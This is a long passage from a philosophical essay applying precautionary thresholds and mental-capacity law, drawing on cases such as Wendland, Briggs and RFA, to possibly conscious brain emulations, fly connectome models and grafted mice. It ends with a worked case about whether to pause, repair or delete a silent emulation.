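| Precaution | C | H | Take it if the probability of consciousness exceeds |
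|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a procedure to the patient beforehand | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Give ordinary pain relief | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Give a dose large enough to slow rehabilitation | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Take a measure as costly as the harm it prevents | 20 | 20 | 50% |

On these figures, a doctor who is 90 percent sure that a patient feels nothing should still explain the procedure and give ordinary pain relief, but not the heavy dose. The probability above which she should treat the patient as conscious differs from one decision to another.

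The same drug can also have different thresholds at different times. Once doctors and family decide to withdraw food and water from a stable patient, which in many countries is the only legal way to let her die, heavy sedation can no longer deprive her of a chance of rehabilitation. C therefore falls almost to zero, and even a slight chance that she is conscious justifies heavy sedation. Birch argues that doctors who give large doses at this stage should not have to fear prosecution.

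Anaesthetists once thought that C was high for newborn babies. In 1985 a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson, underwent hours of heart surgery with a drug that paralysed him but no pain relief. His anaesthetist said that he had been too sick for powerful anaesthetics, and that nobody had demonstrated to her that premature babies feel pain. K. J. S. Anand and colleagues then ran a randomised trial and found that newborns had a massive stress response to surgery under light anaesthesia. The trial didn't prove that the babies were conscious of pain, but it showed that withholding deep anaesthesia was itself dangerous, and in 1987 two American medical societies recommended anaesthesia for newborns. A campaign by Jeffrey's mother probably helped too.

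The precautionary rule gives no answer if nobody knows which action would be better for a particular patient, assuming the patient is conscious. Pain relief is clearly better for someone in pain, but life support is a harder case. Hohwy and Reutens, in *A Case for Increased Caution in End of Life Decisions*, argue that evidence of consciousness in some patients should make doctors more cautious about ending their lives, whereas Kahane and Savulescu think consciousness can strengthen the case for letting a patient die.

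### Precautions in proportion to the risk

Anyone can also abuse the rule by making H large enough. If the harm were a million times the cost, a probability of one in a million would be enough, and people would have to take precautions for bacteria. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Birch gave the example of someone who says that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but is harmless on Wednesdays. Nobody can prove this false, but there is no evidence that waiting until Wednesday would help.

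Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, replaces the question of whether something is sentient with whether it is a "sentience candidate", an "investigation priority" or neither. A sentience candidate is a being for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further research could plausibly show it to be a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch therefore requires some positive evidence before precautions are up for discussion. He counts all patients with sleep-wake cycles as candidates.

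It is reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause a candidate for consciousness to suffer without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Birch (Oxford University Press, 2024) argues that telling people to "err on the side of caution" is not enough, because the phrase covers anything from a tiny gesture to an outrageously expensive programme. He would have a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens discuss each proposal, asking in turn whether it is permissible in principle, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether it imposes more burden than necessary, and whether it is consistent with how society handles similar risks.

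Birch explicitly calls this a procedure, not a decision rule. He notes that people disagree about precise probabilities of sentience, and that there is often no common scale for comparing, say, a patient's pain with a family's distress. These are good reasons not to trust a threshold worked out to the nearest percentage point. But the threshold rule still helps when the answer doesn't depend on exact figures. If doctors' estimates for a patient range from 10 to 60 percent, all of them should accept a precaution with a threshold of about 5 percent, but they will disagree about one with a threshold of 33 percent. The panel would be most useful for precautions of the second kind.

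### Whether the presumption carries over to emulations

Every adult patient was conscious before her injury, so the question is whether the damage has ended her consciousness. For an emulation, people would also have to ask whether it could be conscious at all. The probability is then a product:

*p* = (probability that emulations of this kind can be conscious) × (probability that this one is, if they can be)

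The probability *p* that a patient or an emulation is conscious is the probability that a system of its kind can be conscious, multiplied by the probability that this one is conscious if its kind can be. For a patient, the first number is practically 1. Suppose the second is 0.2 after a poor result on every test. Then *p* is 20 percent for the patient. For an emulation with the same results, someone who puts the first number at 0.3 gets 6 percent, and someone who puts it at 0.05 gets 1 percent. If the threshold for taking a precaution is 5 percent, the first person should take it and the second shouldn't. Sandberg's advice to assume that an emulation could have the original's mental properties amounts to not letting doubts about whether emulations can be conscious decide the matter.

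Further tests on the emulation would mostly change the second number, because both sides of the dispute about software expect the same test results. So even if an emulation passed every test, the first person's estimate could not rise above 30 percent, which is too low for precautions with a threshold of 50 percent. Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests. That is compatible with the rule if consideration means weighing the system's possible interests rather than giving it everything a person would receive.

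Precautions might also work less well on emulations. Morphine relieves a patient's pain because her nervous system resembles those of people who have reported relief. A virtual painkiller in a faulty emulation might act on a badly built circuit. Suppose pain relief normally prevents a harm of 20 and has a downside of 1. If it has only a one-in-four chance of working on the emulation, the expected benefit falls to 5 and the threshold rises from about 5 to about 17 percent. This assumes that a failed painkiller does no damage, which would be a guess in an emulation. Testing painkillers first on emulations that can talk would help, as long as the silent one had similar faults.

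Birch says that an emulation of an insect, fish or mouse is a sentience candidate if it shows the same pattern of behaviour that makes the living animal one. A silent emulation of a person would fail this test, but Birch doesn't require silent patients to pass it. His rule for lab-grown brain organoids suggests a better standard. He would count an organoid as a candidate if it had a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. By this standard, a silent emulation with a working simulated brainstem would be a candidate, whatever else was wrong with it.

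Birch also suggests that a panel on unresponsive patients should include people who have recovered from disorders of consciousness, because they come closest to knowing what such a state is like. A panel on faulty emulations could have no equivalent members until engineers had built such an emulation and repaired it.

### What copying changes

Unlike a patient, an emulation could be copied thousands of times. Bradley and Saad expect developing emulations to take vastly more computation than running them, so companies would have a reason to run many. If a precaution imposes a burden of 1 unit per copy and would prevent 20 units of harm to each copy if the copies are conscious, then making a thousand copies multiplies both figures by a thousand. The probability of consciousness needed to justify the precaution therefore stays at about 5 percent.

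The threshold would change if cost and harm grew at different rates. Suppose engineers could design a virtual painkiller once, at a cost of 1,000, and then copy it for free. The threshold would be 98 percent for a single emulation but about 5 percent for a thousand. Other costs could rise faster than the number of emulations. The first thousand might run on idle computers, while the next million might need electricity that hospitals also need. If the cost per emulation rose from 1 to 20, the threshold would rise to 50 percent.

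Precautionary personhood would be the most burdensome presumption to extend to copies. If each copy counted as a person, a company could create a million voters by copying a file. Each copy might also have a claim to go on running, if persons have such a claim. Accepting Braddock's principle in hospitals has no comparable effect, because it doesn't create more patients.

Errors about identical emulations would also tend to occur together. If a thousand patients each have a 10 percent chance of being conscious, about a hundred of them probably are, whereas a thousand identical emulations in similar conditions, each with the same chance, are probably either all conscious or all not. The expected number is the same, but anyone who especially wants to avoid a catastrophe has a reason to be more careful with the emulations.

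Unlike doctors, engineers can take the precaution of not creating the being. Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. Birch points out that this could mean giving up large economic gains, and that there is no obvious way to weigh them against the suffering a moratorium might prevent. He proposes instead that companies whose work creates even a small risk of sentience should need a licence and follow a code of good practice. He adds that regulation should anticipate future technology, because new systems could arrive faster than governments can respond.

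### The fly models

The fruit fly projects of September 2026 let people try out these ideas on real software. Mineault denied that the models are conscious, partly in reply to a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. The 1994 task force was just as emphatic in denying that the patients it considered were conscious, but those patients had once been conscious and still had working brainstems, so the case for consciousness was much stronger for them than for the fly models.

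Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that living flies have experiences, a 30 percent chance that software can have them, and a 1 percent chance that these models reproduce what matters, given how much they leave out. Multiplying these gives about a 0.09 percent chance that the models have experiences. A precaution would then be worth taking only if the harm it prevented were more than about 1,100 times the burden it imposed. Leaving a simulated damage signal out of a joke demonstration might qualify, but halting connectome research would not. Birch counts adult insects as sentience candidates on evidence such as their behaviour, which the demonstrations don't reproduce. The models are at most an investigation priority, the category in which he puts living nematode worms.

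Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agrees that the fly model is unlikely to be sentient but describes a "nagging feeling of wrongness" about the projects. One reason is that the connectome comes from a living fly, and Webb asks how people who show no respect for such a model will treat one taken from a cat or a human baby. The other is a small chance, in Webb's view, that later sentient software will descend from the model. Webb doesn't want the projects to stop, because stopping them would be inconsistent when scientists have bred and killed uncountable millions of real flies. Webb asks only for some respect, gratitude and perhaps forgiveness.

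Most of Webb's argument concerns people's habits, so the threshold rule, which weighs harm to the being itself, doesn't cover it. Like Birch's proposal on regulation, the argument looks ahead to systems that don't exist yet. Showing respect takes so little effort that the chance of benefit need not be high. But Webb offers no evidence that small rituals would change how anyone later treats a cat or human emulation, and a licensing scheme seems more likely to do so.

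### Mice with human cortical tissue

On 16 September 2026 *Nature* published a study in which Kaganovsky and colleagues bred mice without much of the cerebral cortex and hippocampus. The mice had about half the usual amount of brain tissue. Soon after birth, the researchers transplanted four human cortical organoids into the empty space. The grafts grew and made working connections with the mouse's brain and spinal cord, according to Scimex's *Mice implanted with lab-grown human brain tissue* (2026). The aim is to study human brain disorders such as cerebral palsy (NPR, *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease*, 2026).

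The presumption of consciousness fits these altered mice much better than it fits emulations. Few people doubt that ordinary mice can suffer, and the altered mice keep most of the deeper brain structures that Merker and Panksepp consider important. As with a patient, the starting probability of consciousness is high, and the question is what the alteration has done. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) describes three possibilities that would matter for the animals' welfare. A mouse might suffer more than before, still suffer but lose its usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret.

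The behavioural tests don't settle which, if any, is true. Mice with grafts, mice without a cortex and normal mice all withdrew similarly from heat and touch, but a reflex can survive when the unpleasantness of pain has changed. Nita Farahany and Anil Seth point out that the grafted mice spent less time in the centre of a darkened chamber than the other two groups, and reared up on their hind legs less often than normal mice. Researchers usually read both behaviours as possible signs of anxiety, but in mice with altered brains they might instead reflect poor coordination, which the study also found.

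Here the threshold rule applies to the probability that the graft has increased or concealed suffering, because sentience itself is hardly in doubt. If extra welfare checks have a threshold of 5 percent, the anxiety results are probably enough to justify them. Stopping the study would mean giving up research that might help sick people, so it would need stronger evidence. Farahany and Seth propose checks at preset intervals, and oversight committees with the power to pause or end the work if the usual signs of distress become unreliable. Lavazza would also count harms outside the tests, such as the researchers' killing of most littermates born with an intact cortex to reduce competition for food and care.

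Lavazza mainly recommends repeating the welfare assessment as the graft matures, because the capacity to suffer may change. Engineers repairing a faulty emulation would need to do the same. If they reconnected its simulated thalamus one week and its speech areas the next, it might be able to suffer for a week before it could tell anyone.

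## Decisions for an emulation that cannot decide

An emulation that could suffer before it could speak would need someone to decide whether to keep it running, pause it, repair it or delete it. Doctors, families and judges make similar decisions for patients who can't make their own. The rules for those decisions apply to people, and no country's law yet counts software as a person, but the reasons behind the rules may still hold for emulations.

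### Capacity for a particular decision

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, everyone must presume that an adult can make her own decisions unless someone shows that an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a man with dementia may be able to choose where to spend the afternoon but not whether to sell his house.

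Other people must also give her all practicable help before they conclude she can't decide. Ireland has built more of its law around such help. Under a 2015 act, a person can appoint an assistant to gather and explain information, or a co-decision-maker to decide jointly with them. The Irish Supreme Court has since considered how capacity relates to a person's will and preferences, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026).

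A presumption of capacity would protect a talking emulation from a company that called it incompetent whenever it objected to something. The presumption would have less factual support than it does for people, because most adults can make most of their own decisions and nobody knows how many faulty emulations could. But it would also require whoever claims the emulation is incompetent to produce the evidence, and a company that can read every simulated neuron is better able to do that than the emulation is.

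Under the 2005 act, someone who can retain information only briefly may still have the capacity to decide. An emulation with frozen connections could likewise choose how to furnish its virtual room, provided it could follow the conversation. Engineers running a week of tests on it would have to ask for its consent before each one, because it wouldn't remember having agreed.

Engineers could also offer help that no carer can, such as speeding an emulation up so that it has a week to consider a question they need answered within an hour. If it had lost the drive to answer, they could raise its simulated dopamine, much as doctors prescribe amantadine. But a setting that helps an emulation to answer might also change its answer. Engineers could check for this by trying the new setting on questions in which the company has no stake. If the emulation answered more consistently, the change would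 appear to support its decision-making. If it agreed with everything more often, nobody should rely on its consent.

### Whether a yes or no can be consent

The 2005 act accepts any means of communication, so a brain signal could in principle express a valid choice. But communicating a choice is only the last of the four abilities. Hawkins cites a review by Istace, who notes that severely brain-injured patients tire quickly and have fluctuating attention, which makes it very hard to discuss risks, benefits and alternatives through yes-or-no questions. Hawkins expects only a small subset of patients to be able to give informed consent this way.

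Robert Wendland's case shows how hard such answers can be to interpret. A truck crash in California in 1993 left him conscious but severely disabled, and in 1997 his doctor questioned him using a yes/no board. According to the California Supreme Court's opinion, *Conservatorship of Wendland* (Werdegar 2001), he answered questions such as "Are you sitting up?" correctly most of the time. He then indicated that he had pain, but not in his legs or buttocks, and that he wanted the staff to leave him alone. When asked whether he wanted to die, he did not answer.

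The court found that silence difficult to ignore, since he had given plausible answers to other questions about his wishes. But the silence is weak evidence, because he might have been undecided, tired or unwilling to say, or might not have understood. His doctor thought he probably understood some of the questions but not all. A third option on the board, meaning "I don't know" or "ask me later", would have helped a little.

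Repeating a question reduces some errors. Suppose a patient's signal matches the answer she intends 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, doctors who ask five times and take the majority answer will read her correctly 94 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't help if she has misunderstood the question. To test her understanding, doctors could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the treatment. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. To see whether she was weighing the options, they could vary the terms and ask, for example, whether she would still want the operation if she might lose her sight as a result. A patient who passed all this would have a good claim to have consented, but few patients could keep answering for long enough.

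Such a high standard would be a mistake for smaller matters. If a patient signals that she wants the television on, her carers should turn it on. Hawkins argues that asking patients what they think may be worthwhile for its own sake, because it gives them back some control.

Engineers could restart an emulation's session whenever its attention drifted, but they could also abuse restarts to get its consent. Suppose an emulation agrees to an experiment in only 10 percent of runs from slightly different saved states. After 22 runs there is a 90 percent chance that it will have agreed at least once, and a company could keep that run and discard the rest. Its consent would therefore mean little unless the company recorded every run and showed them all to someone independent.

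### Deciding on the patient's behalf

When a patient can't decide, American doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. According to Hawkins, the surrogate usually starts by reporting what the patient said she wanted. If she never said, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, which means applying her values to the decision. If nobody knows enough about her values, the surrogate decides according to her best interests.

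A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues covered studies that asked patients and their surrogates the same hypothetical questions about treatment. Surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly only 68 percent of the time.

In England and Wales the only test is best interests, but it includes the patient's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Judges there have disagreed about how much weight those wishes deserve against the preservation of life.

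Substituted judgment for a faulty emulation might draw on a better-working emulation from the same scan. The second emulation would share the original person's values and could say what it would want in the faulty one's place. It would probably predict the faulty emulation's wishes better than a spouse would. But it would be judging an impaired life from outside, as healthy people do when they imagine disability, and it might also be competing with the faulty emulation for the same computers.

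The original could instead choose a surrogate before the scan. In *Wendland*, Werdegar distinguished an agent freely appointed by the patient from a conservator appointed by a court. People presumably choose someone they trust who knows their wishes, whereas a judge may appoint a stranger. A company that merely owns the server resembles neither, since nobody chose it for its knowledge of the person and no judge has examined its motives.

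### From Quinlan to Wendland

American law on withdrawing life support largely began with the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman whom doctors diagnosed as vegetative after her brain lost oxygen. Her parents wanted to disconnect her ventilator, and the county prosecutor threatened to charge the hospital with homicide. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the withdrawal. According to Hawkins, the ruling's moral basis was the neurologist Fred Plum's testimony that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state. She kept breathing after doctors removed the ventilator and lived until 1985.

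Wendland's case was harder because he was conscious. His wife, Rose, had approved surgery three times to replace a dislodged feeding tube. In 1995 she refused a fourth operation, saying that he would not have wanted it. All 20 members of the hospital's ethics committee supported her, but they hadn't spoken to his mother or his sister, who went to court to stop her from withdrawing tube feeding. Rose and his brother recalled him saying that he would never want to live "like a vegetable".

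The California Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Rose in August 2001, a few weeks after Robert had died of pneumonia. It held that a conservator may withhold food and water from a conscious patient only on clear and convincing evidence that he wanted this or that it is in his best interest. Robert's general remark about being a vegetable was not enough, because he had never described the condition he was in. Werdegar justified the high standard by arguing that a wrong decision to let a patient die, unlike a wrong decision to treat him, cannot be corrected later.

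Courts in other states had reasoned similarly. In 1995 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to let Michael Martin's wife stop his feeding. Martin was minimally conscious and had once indicated "no" when asked whether there were times he didn't want to go on living, though witnesses disagreed about how far to trust his answers. In 1997 the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to allow the same for a woman with dementia who had said she would rather die of cancer than lose her mind. New Jersey's court had been more flexible in 1985, when it would have allowed withdrawal without any evidence of the patient's wishes if treatment only prolonged severe and unavoidable pain.

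The California ruling covers only conscious patients who have a conservator and have neither left instructions nor appointed an agent. *The Robert Wendland case* (2002) notes that the court set an easier standard for some cases where the patient has no conservator, and that it left many questions open.

### The English rulings

In 1993 the House of Lords treated feeding Tony Bland, who was permanently vegetative, as futile, so there were no benefits to weigh against the burdens. Minimally conscious patients were different because they might benefit from being alive. The 2011 ruling on M, the woman who wept at certain songs and seemed to enjoy the garden, was the first about such a patient (ObiterJ, 2011). The judge, Baker, accepted that her family had truthfully reported her earlier remarks, but he gave the remarks little weight because she had not been thinking of a minimally conscious state.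 He also held that every proposal to stop feeding a permanently vegetative or minimally conscious patient must go to court.

Later judges gave patients' views more influence. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that decision-makers should try to see matters from the patient's point of view. In 2016 the Court of Protection, which decides for people who lack capacity, considered the case of Paul Briggs, who had been minimally conscious since a traffic accident. His doctors wanted six months of rehabilitation. Even in the best outcome they foresaw, he would still need others for all his physical care. Staff had tried a yes/no switch, but muscle spasms made it unreliable, and he might have found it hard to press it twice for "no".

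Charles (2016), in *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another*, accepted that Briggs's life had value and that there was a very strong presumption in favour of preserving it. But Charles was sure that Briggs would have refused treatment, and treated this as decisive even though Briggs had left no valid written refusal. Charles stressed that the best interests test is not a substituted judgment test, since a patient's probable choice doesn't always prevail. The Court of Appeal later overturned Charles's use of the legal procedure that had secured legal aid for Briggs's wife, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Director of Legal Aid Casework et al v Briggs* (2017).

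According to BioEdge, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that doctors no longer need a court order to stop feeding a patient if they follow the 2005 act and agree with the family about the patient's best interests.

The Court of Appeal has since held that doctors can't avoid the best interests test by calling the withdrawal of treatment a purely clinical decision. The case concerned Robert Barnor, whose doctors considered further dialysis futile after a series of strokes (Solicitors Journal, *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier*, 2026). By the end of 2026, the Supreme Court had agreed to decide whether the health service itself must take such disputes to court (Evangelicals Now, *Court questions*, 2026).

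The test can also favour treatment that looks medically pointless. In *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis refused to let a hospital stop feeding a man with a prolonged disorder of consciousness who had long held spiritual beliefs.

In 2026 one judge, McKendrick, reached different decisions in two feeding cases within months. *Court Rules Treatment Should Stop for Man in Prolonged Disorder of Consciousness* (Solicitor News, 2026) reports his August ruling that feeding was no longer in the best interests of a 28-year-old man who had been in a prolonged disorder of consciousness for over six years. He later let feeding continue for RFA, a minimally conscious woman of 60 who couldn't signal yes or no. She recognised her husband and daughter, responded to a favourite singer and seemed free of pain. Mental Capacity Law and Policy (2026), in *The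 Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom*, quotes his view that she still held on, "by a fine margin", to the family and art she had cherished.

McKendrick gave little weight to the idea that someone was "a fighter" who would have wanted to live, because healthy people can't easily imagine such a condition. The same reasoning counts against casual remarks about not wanting to live like a vegetable. Unlike Wendland and M, someone who volunteers for a brain scan could leave much better evidence of her wishes. Before signing, she could go through the likely faults with the engineers and say what she would want in each case.

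### Pausing, copying and repairing

Werdegar demands strong evidence for ending a patient's life support because the decision can't be undone. By the same reasoning, deleting the only copy of an emulation calls for at least as much evidence. Saving an emulation's state and stopping it needs much less evidence if the saved state is intact, because engineers can restart it later.

Waiting would also harm a paused emulation less than it harms a patient. Lieven, in *NHS Kent & Medway Integrated Care Board v OQD & Anor*, considered a man who had been fed by tube, in essentially the same condition, for 12 years. If he was aware and miserable, he lived through all 12, whereas a paused emulation would experience nothing and wouldn't age while engineers looked for a repair. Doctors sometimes press families to decide soon after an injury, while the patient still depends on a machine that could be switched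 off. An emulation's family wouldn't face that deadline.

But during a pause the emulation's children would grow older without it, and its saved state could be lost. If the chance of loss through decay, bankruptcy or obsolete equipment is 1 percent a year, the chance of loss within 50 years is about 40 percent. Two organisations could each keep a copy and promptly replace any that failed. This would greatly reduce the risk if their failures were independent, but it would also give more people the chance to run the emulation illicitly. Whoever orders a pause should set a date to review it and reserve money for restarting the emulation, so that the pause doesn't amount to deletion.

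Engineers could also copy a faulty emulation and try a repair on the copy. *Can software suffer?* lists questions that Sandberg considers unsettled, including what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation and leaves others running. The answer may depend on whether the versions have diverged. If neither version has run since the copying, deleting one destroys no memory or experience that the other lacks. Once each has run on its own for a month, deleting either one destroys a month of life that doesn't exist elsewhere.

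Successfully repairing a copy would leave an awkward choice, because the copy might talk and remember while the faulty original stayed in storage, no better off. Repairing the original directly, with a backup in case it went wrong, would be more like treating a patient.

Repairing emulations by trial and error could also make some copies suffer for the benefit of others. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working, engineers will need ten attempts on average, and nine copies will have run with failed repairs. English law lets researchers expose people who lack capacity to no more than negligible risk if the research can't benefit them. A comparable rule for emulations would push engineers to test new parts separately and to run the whole model only when they expected the repair to work.

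### When the maker is also the guardian

A company that made an emulation might own the computer it runs on, hold the only copy, decide what counted as a fault and speak on the emulation's behalf. The emulation would then be extremely vulnerable to the company under the definition Chomanski uses, which applies when someone lacks something she needs to flourish, can get it only from one other party, and that party is free to withhold it.

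Chomanski doesn't rule out creating emulations. In one thought experiment, a genie offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child with a good chance of a decent life, on condition that one man, Balthasar, will always be able to alter the child's moods or kill it by pressing a button. Accepting seems permissible if everyone in that world reliably acts justly, and monstrous if everyone enjoys cruelty. Real people fall between the two, so Chomanski thinks whether accepting is permissible depends mainly on what institutions would stop Balthasar from abusing his power.

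The usual remedies are licences for creators, monitoring and punishment. Chomanski objects that imperfect people would run these systems too. Companies could capture a licensing body, several studies have found that child protection investigations do not improve children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects. Chomanski proposes competition instead. Emulations that could earn money would hire protection agencies and leave those that served them badly, or choose their country of citizenship.

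A silent emulation couldn't do any of this. Chomanski admits that the scheme would probably fail for emulated animals, which can't make contracts, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same could apply to a silent human emulation. This might give people a reason to look for abused emulations, but Chomanski accepts that it would also give plaintiffs a financial interest in abuse. Chomanski suggests that liability insurers might limit this problem. If the emulation is the same person as the original, it would be simpler for the original to hire an agency before the scan.

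Chomanski judges public institutions by their record but has no comparable record for competing protection agencies. The English courts offer evidence for both sides. The Court of Protection's further judgment in *OQD* was the fifth to raise very similar concerns about the Royal Hospital for Neuro-disability's approach to withdrawing feeding, including delays in reviewing patients' best interests. An institution responsible for vulnerable people had evidently been failing some of them for years. But judges found out, partly because the Official Solicitor, an independent lawyer who represents people without capacity, pressed the issue. Whatever other protections emulations have, an emulation's representative should not work for its maker and should be able to see the records of every run.

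### Emulation "patients" without a cure

In a passage that BioEdge quotes, Sandberg argues that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a biological human, it is wrong to do so to an emulation in the same condition. He adds that researchers might therefore accumulate many emulation "patients" that used up resources, taught them nothing and had no realistic chance of a cure.

The argument is sound within its limits, but hospitals are less constrained than its premise implies. Since the Quinlan case, the law has allowed doctors to stop treating some patients, including Briggs, who was conscious. If an emulation's life was going badly and its original would have refused such a life, someone could stop running the emulation on the same grounds.

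Storing stopped emulations would also relieve much of the burden. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses, and each needs one byte for its strength and five for the address of the neuron it acts on, an emulation would take up 600 terabytes, or 20 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. A more detailed model would need more space, but storing thousands of stopped emulations would still cost far less than running them.

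Emulations that could enjoy life but not recover would still cost money to keep running. English courts choose only among the treatments on offer to a patient and can't order a health service to pay for others. An emulation's maker has less excuse than a health service for refusing to pay, because it created the need. It would be reasonable to require companies, before they start an emulation, to set aside enough money to run it for a normal lifespan, so that neither a hospital nor the emulation has to pay for a mistake.

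### Metzinger's comparison with impaired infants

Metzinger thinks nobody should create such patients. In a 2003 passage that Gizmodo reprints, he imagines scientists asking for money to engineer infants with cognitive and emotional deficits in order to study their development. Any decent ethics committee would refuse. He argues that the first conscious machines would have similar deficits and would experience them, but would have no representative on the committee.

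Metzinger's scientists want the deficits, while most engineers would try to avoid them. This makes the engineers less blameworthy, but not blameless if they know that early emulations will almost certainly be faulty. A team that deliberately built faulty emulations to study brain damage would not have that excuse.

Another objection is that the infants would not exist without the experiment, so if their lives were worth living on the whole, it is hard to say whom the scientists would have harmed. Few people would approve of the experiment for that reason, so either it is wrong for some other reason, such as the scientists' willingness to use children as tools, or the common reaction is mistaken. Metzinger could give the same reply about emulations.

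In his comparison, he also assumes that deficits cause suffering. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites research in which many people with serious, lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. A faulty emulation might be content too, unless its faults caused pain or terror.

The comparison with making an infant fits worst when the original is a dying woman who understands the risks and hopes to survive as an emulation. If the emulation would be her, the scan is more like dangerous surgery, and she can consent to it. If the emulation would be someone else, she has consented on behalf of another person, and Metzinger's objection applies. The objection is strongest against emulations that researchers make purely for study, especially in large numbers.

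### Caring for a patient and creating one

A duty to care for someone who exists doesn't give anyone permission to bring her into existence. Hospitals must treat people hurt in car crashes, but being able to treat them well doesn't entitle anyone to cause a crash. So even if people would treat a faulty emulation as well as doctors treat Wendland or RFA, that would not answer Metzinger's objection to making one.

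The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a life worth continuing from a life worth starting. The judge in RFA's case narrowly decided to let her feeding continue because she still had her family and her music, but that is no reason to put another woman in her condition. If engineers abandon an emulation before it has ever run, there may be no one who loses anything, except a dying original who hoped to survive through it. Once it has run, stopping it for good might deprive someone of a future.

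Restarting a stored emulation that has already lived would be like waking a patient. Running a new scan for the first time would be closer to starting a life, and should require better evidence that the life will be good. Engineers couldn't avoid that requirement by running a doubtful scan for a minute and then treating it as a patient.

### A silent emulation that may be aware

Suppose Tomas, who was dying of cancer, agreed to a scan and appointed his sister Ana to decide for his emulation if it couldn't. The emulation can hear but has no working output. In a test with the safeguards needed for silent emulations, it correctly answers 16 of 20 yes-or-no questions about objects it has just been shown through a simulated camera. Someone guessing would do at least that well about 0.6 percent of the time. The next day it gets only 11 right. Ana and the company accept for now that emulations can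 be conscious.

The company should first take the easiest precautions, which are to stop other experiments on the emulation, tell it where it is and what has gone wrong, and let Ana talk to it. An independent advocate with access to the records and the power to halt a run should join her, because the company may want to keep studying an interesting case.

On a good day, the advocate asks the emulation whether it would like to be paused while its voice is repaired, and explains that it will notice no gap. It signals yes four times out of five. If each signal is right 80 percent of the time, an emulation that means yes is 64 times as likely to give that result as one that means no. This isn't full consent, because nobody has shown that the emulation can weigh the alternatives. But the pause is reversible, Ana agrees to it, and the emulation's answers favor it.

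| Option | Main risk | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it running as it is | Months of isolation, perhaps with pain | No, it will have lived through them |
| Pause it and design a repair | The company loses the state or never restarts it | Yes, if the state is intact |
| Run a copy with an untested repair | The copy suffers and the original gains nothing | The original is unharmed, but the copy has had the experience |
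| Delete it | It loses whatever future it had | No |

Pausing is the best choice here. The company stores the state in two places and agrees with Ana on a review date. Because the fault is in the output, engineers can develop a new voice using recordings of the emulation's motor activity, without running the rest of the brain. Once the voice works on the recordings, they install it in the original, keep the backup, and restart the emulation.

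Even if the emulation had signalled that it wanted to be deleted, the people running it should have paused it first. Pausing would end any suffering at once, whereas ending a patient's suffering at once usually takes sedation or death. They could then repair its voice so that it could explain its wish. If it understood its situation and still wanted to stop for good, it would be like a competent patient who refuses life support.

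If the voice never works, Ana and the advocate will have to choose between running the emulation as it is and leaving it in storage. They could decide much as RFA's judge did. If it used its yes and no to ask for music and for Ana's company, and signalled that it was glad to be awake, they should run it. If it signalled pain that they couldn't relieve, they should keep it paused and reconsider when repair methods improve. Deleting it would require clear evidence that Tomas, knowing about this kind of fault, would have preferred deletion to storage.
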